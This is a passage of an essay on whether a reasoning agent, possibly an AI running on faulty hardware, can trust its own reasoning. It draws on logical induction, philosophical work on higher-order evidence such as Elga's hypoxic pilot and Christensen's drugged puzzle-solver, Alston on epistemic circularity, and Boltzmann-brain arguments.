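An example in the style of Turing's work on the halting problem shows how this can happen. A program Q queries the system about whether Q will ever stop. Q stops at once if the answer is no, and runs forever if the answer is yes or the system declines to answer. Either answer would be false, so an accurate system declines. A person who assumes that the system is accurate can therefore conclude that Q never stops. If the system assumed its own accuracy and reasoned the same way, it would answer no, and Q would stop.

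The difficulty matters in practice when a machine is about to rewrite its own program. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that the machine would ideally establish beforehand that every theorem it proves after the change will be true, but it can't establish even that its present reasoning is sound. One solution is to let the new version prove theorems without acting on them. This might mean forbidding the machine to rewrite certain parts of its code, which then have to be trusted.

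### Prices instead of proofs

An agent that makes estimates instead of proofs can change its mind, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* finds it plausible that a system of revisable estimates could trust itself. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show how something close to this can work. Their method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and it has four ingredients:

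- A deductive process adds sentences to a list day by day and never removes any. It is usually a theorem prover, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the theory it works from as "trusted".
- A market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence each day. The price is the agent's probability for the sentence, and a share is worth $1 if the sentence is true.
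- Traders buy and sell shares at those prices. An efficient trader is one whose daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
- A world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". On each day, only the worlds that make every listed sentence true count towards the value of a trader's holdings.

A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, across all days and all worlds propositionally consistent with what has been proved by each day, are bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

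Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement joins the list of proved theorems on day 10, the trader is never down more than $4.50, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit. This market fails the criterion, and to pass it would have to raise the price towards $1. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion for any deductive process.

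This one criterion implies a form of self-trust. Roughly, if the agent conditions on a sentence's price being above 0.95 on some later day, then in the long run it gives that sentence a probability of at least 0.95. The agent expects its later opinions to be better informed than its present ones.

This result holds even for paradoxical sentences, because a trader's orders must change smoothly with the price. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it. If the price were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. Over a long series of such sentences, the prices get so close to 80 cents that traders can't tell whether a given price will be above or below it.

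### Trust in the algorithm and trust in the machine

The later price in the self-trust theorem is the one that the algorithm defines, which may differ from what a faulty machine displays. Suppose tomorrow's correct price is equally likely to be 0.97 or 0.03, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a fault swaps them on the display. An agent that trusts the correct price completely, and sees 0.97 displayed, should give the sentence a probability of

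0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.876.

The theorem supplies the trust in the algorithm. The 10 per cent has to come from somewhere else, such as tests of the hardware.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the market's probabilities come to reflect trust in the theory behind its own list. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the market assigns on day n to the theory yielding no contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. But the probability it assigns to the theory being consistent at every length does not approach 1. The proof also assumes that the theory is consistent, so the result isn't evidence of its consistency.

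### One false theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss what happens if the theorem prover makes a single mistake, but their definition of exploitation determines the result. Suppose program P outputs 1, but on day 10 a faulty core adds "P outputs 0" to the list. The prover is otherwise complete, so it eventually proves that P does not output 0, say on day 1,000.

From day 10 to day 999, the only worlds that count are those in which P outputs 0. A trader who buys one share of the false sentence each day at 50 cents appears to be $499.50 ahead on day 999, so avoiding losses to such a trader means raising the price of a falsehood. On day 1,000 the list contradicts itself. From then on, no world makes every sentence on it true, so there are no worlds in which to value anyone's holdings.

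The trader's recorded values therefore stay between −$4.50 and $499.50. Every other trader's values also have an upper limit, because each has made only finitely many trades by day 999. No trader exploits any market, so every market satisfies the criterion, including one that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at zero forever. The algorithm may still produce sensible prices after the mistake, but satisfying the criterion is no longer a reason to expect them.

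If a false entry never causes a contradiction, however, its price approaches $1. Ordinary arithmetic, if it is consistent, can't refute the sentence "arithmetic is inconsistent", so the list would stay free of contradictions if the prover listed that sentence by mistake. The price of "P outputs 0" would also approach $1 if the faulty core listed it and suppressed every theorem that conflicted with it.

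A designer might try to prevent both problems by listing only what the prover did, for example "the prover reported that P outputs 0". Market prices could reflect doubt about the prover, but nothing on the list would settle what P outputs, and traders could no longer profit from knowing it. The list therefore has to contain some sentences that everybody treats as true.

Logical induction also falls short of what Kosoy wants from a theory of agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls for guarantees that show which facts an agent can learn and how fast. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on speed, that the algorithm wastes resources, and that it makes no decisions, even about what to think about next. Kosoy's metacognitive agent, by contrast, chooses which programs to run. Early prices in logical induction can also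 be absurd. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, the market on day 17 prices "A and B" at 0.12 and B alone at 0.01, which would make the probability of A given B 1,200 per cent. A theorem about the limit would not protect an agent that met a trap on day 17.

### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

An agent can learn from tests, error logs and past mistakes that its reasoning may be impaired. Philosophers call such information higher-order evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation.

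Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgment but leaves people feeling confident and relaxed. Elga argues that she should become much less sure of her calculation, even if the altitude has had no effect on her and she made no mistake.

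For a numerical version, suppose that her yes-or-no conclusions are right 99 per cent of the time when she is well and 50 per cent of the time when she is impaired. The second figure is the one that Ye, in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, uses for a similar pilot. If there is a 20 per cent chance that she is impaired, the chance that her conclusion is right is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.892.

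The change can reverse her decision. If running out of fuel is a loss of 100 and turning back is a loss of 5, flying on has an expected loss of 1 when she is 99 per cent sure she has enough fuel. At 89.2 per cent, the expected loss rises to 10.8, which is more than the loss from turning back, so she should turn back.

### Objections to lowering confidence

The case for staying confident is that the pilot's altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel she has. The gauge readings and the distance haven't changed, and if her arithmetic was right, they still imply that she will arrive. On this view, a rational agent believes what its evidence supports, and the pilot's evidence supports her original conclusion as strongly as before.

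Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, accepts much of this description but still thinks that confidence should fall. In his example, someone solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time without noticing. He happens to be immune, and his answer follows logically from the puzzle. Christensen asks whether it would be reasonable for the solver to bet heavily on his answer, or to use similar reasoning to set a critical patient's dose without having someone check it. If not, the solver must at least partly set aside his original reasons, even though they are perfectly good.

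Christensen admits that this has a drawback, because an agent that reasons flawlessly but gets misleading evidence of a fault must give up a belief that logic fully supports. He thinks even a perfect reasoner would have to do so, because reasoning perfectly doesn't entitle anyone to ignore evidence.

The evidence also affects people differently. A friend who knows about the drug and sees the same puzzle can remain sure of the answer, because her coffee wasn't drugged. An engineer who repeats an agent's calculation on another computer is in the friend's position. She can rely fully on the data and the agent can't, even though both have the same data and the same warning about the agent's processor.

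Time can make the same difference. Christensen describes a scientist who knows on Sunday that a certain experimental result would strongly support her hypothesis. If she learns on Monday that the result came in and that somebody drugged her breakfast, she shouldn't be confident in the hypothesis. But on Sunday she can see that the hypothesis would very probably be true in that situation. If the problem were a miscalibrated instrument instead of a drug, her Sunday and Monday judgments would agree.

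An agent could use this gap by planning ahead. Before entering a region of high radiation, it could work out what to do for each possible reading and store the answers, so that its processor would only have to look one up later. This helps only if the agent can trust its memory, and Christensen notes that the remedy would not work against a drug that might also distort memories.

Elga accepts the argument for lowering confidence only when an influence may have made people violate their own standards of reasoning. A scholar chooses between Oxford and Harvard by tossing a coin, and later learns that he would hold the opposite view on a philosophical question if he had gone to the other university. If both universities teach the same standards but their students defer too readily to local experts, the scholar should become less sure. If they teach different standards and their students apply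 them perfectly, Elga thinks the scholar may keep his view.

Most hardware faults resemble a lack of oxygen, because the machine breaks rules that the agent accepts. A flipped bit in the stored rules is more like the second university case. The agent might follow the altered rules perfectly and find nothing wrong by its own standards, so Elga's principle would give it no special reason to doubt its conclusions. Designers could change that by making agreement with the original specification one of the agent's standards and letting the agent compare its rules with a protected copy.

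### The correction runs on the same machine

In a footnote, Elga assumes for simplicity that hypoxia doesn't affect how the pilot responds to the warning that she may be hypoxic. This is a large assumption, because a pilot too impaired to divide fuel by distance may also fail to work out 0.892, or may conclude that the warning doesn't apply. Her correction helps only if the reasoning behind it still works, so that reasoning is the part of her mind she has to trust.

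The pilot might then discount the correction as well. Applying the same rule to 0.892 gives 0.8 × 0.892 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.814, then 0.751, and about 0.55 after ten rounds. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that repeated corrections of this kind would eventually destroy all belief. But the pilot would be wrong to repeat the correction, because the first calculation already includes the 20 per cent chance that she lacks oxygen, and each further round counts the same risk again. A second discount would be right only if the correction had a separate chance of failing.

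This stops the slide towards one half, but it doesn't show that the pilot did the first calculation properly. Designers can help by keeping the correction simple and preparing it in advance. A rule such as "above this altitude, turn back unless somebody on the ground confirms the fuel" is much easier for an impaired pilot to follow than a probability calculation.

### Trust without independent evidence

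The philosopher William Alston argued in the 1980s that nobody can show sense perception to be reliable without relying on it. For example, someone might look at a cup, believe that a cup is there, check the belief by looking, and record a success. After many successes, she concludes that her eyesight is good. Alston called such arguments epistemically circular. He thought they could still justify their conclusion if the faculty really is reliable, but they can't settle the question for someone who doubts its reliability.

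Suppose, using the pilot's numbers, that an agent starts with a 20 per cent probability that its machine is impaired, answers ten questions, and checks each answer against itself. It scores ten out of ten. If it treats these as real successes, its probability that the machine is impaired falls to about one in 3,700. It would get the same score and reach the same conclusion if the machine were impaired. Christensen's drugged subject would make a similar mistake if he argued that he must be immune because his answer was right.

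On Alston's view, an agent with a sound machine may be justified in trusting it on the basis of the machine's record. The agent can't use that record to find out whether the machine is sound. For that, it needs a check that doesn't rely on the machine, such as bets whose results reach the agent some other way.

Elga traces a general form of scepticism to a single step, from "I have no independent reason to think that I avoided error" to "it would be unreasonable to be confident that I did". He thinks the step must fail somewhere, because otherwise nobody could reasonably be confident of anything, but he doesn't say where.

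Every inquiry takes some things for granted. The philosopher Crispin Wright argued that people are entitled to trust such a presupposition without evidence if they have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would depend on further presuppositions that are no more secure. On this view, a person doing a sum may trust her basic ability to reason, because any argument for that ability would rely on it.

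This would entitle an agent to trust whatever component does its most basic reasoning, until it has good evidence of a fault, such as a failed test. The entitlement wouldn't cover the Simulator in Kosoy's design if the agent had a more reliable way to check the Simulator's reports, because the second condition would fail. Nor does the entitlement guarantee that the trust is correct. An agent with an undetected fault that inverts its conclusions may be as entitled to trust its machine as an agent with a sound one, but the entitlement won't reduce its regret.

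Elga also distinguishes judgments from perceptions. Suppose a coin toss last night decided whether somebody would put your brain in a vat and feed it false experiences. It would be absurd to conclude from your experiences that the coin must have landed the right way. You can treat your experiences as possibly misleading, as drivers do with mirrors that make cars look further away, but you can't treat all your judgments that way at once, because you need some of them to assess the others. Likewise, a Learner can treat the Simulator's reports as doubtful data, but it can't doubt all its own conclusions in the same way.

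### Theories that undermine their own evidence

Some hypotheses about a faulty mind are so extreme that nobody could have good grounds for believing them. Physicists have met one such hypothesis in cosmology. In a universe that lasts long enough, particles will occasionally form a Boltzmann brain, which is a brain that arises by chance with a full set of false memories. In some models these brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, which suggests that you are probably one.

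An agent can't establish that its reasoning is trustworthy just by observing its surroundings. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), the physicist Sean Carroll imagines a scientist who checks whether the radiation left over from the Big Bang is still there a second later. It is, though it should have vanished if she were a random fluctuation. But in a universe where most observers are random fluctuations, most of those who remember making that check are fluctuations too, and their memory of it is false.

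Carroll therefore rejects these models on other grounds. People believe them because of what they know about physics, but if the models are true, that apparent knowledge probably comes from a random arrangement of particles and has no connection to the world. He calls such a theory cognitively unstable because nobody can justifiably accept it. Partly for pragmatic reasons, he recommends giving the theory a prior probability at or very near zero, though he concedes that it might still be true.

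Other physicists agree that the worry is misplaced but disagree about why. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning can rule out these theories if we can calculate how probable our observations are under each. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, object that the argument relies on records of the past to establish the laws of physics and then concludes that those records are wrong. *Realism about the external world* (2026) points out that physics alone doesn't determine how strongly we should believe that we are Boltzmann brains. That requires a further principle, such as assigning equal probability to being each observer whose situation looks the same from the inside.

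For an agent, the comparable hypothesis is that its machine produces only noise. Any calculation behind this conclusion would itself be noise, so Carroll's argument would allow the agent to set the hypothesis aside. But suppose the agent reasons in 20 steps to the milder conclusion that each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of error. If that is true, the whole argument has about an 82 per cent chance (0.99^20) of being free of errors, so the agent can believe the conclusion without undermining the argument for it. A conclusion that each step has a 50 per cent chance of error would undermine its own argument, because the chance of an error-free argument would be about one in a million.

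The agent therefore can't use instability to dismiss the faults that engineers actually find, because a machine that gets one power of 1.1 wrong, or inverts one report in a hundred, leaves most of the agent's reasoning intact, including the reasoning that might reveal the fault. Carroll also warns that if we accept a theory in which most observers like us are deceived, we shouldn't assume that we are exceptions, because we have no evidence that distinguishes us from the rest. Similarly, if one processor in a thousand is defective and the agent knows nothing special about its own, it should assume a one in a thousand chance that its own is defective.
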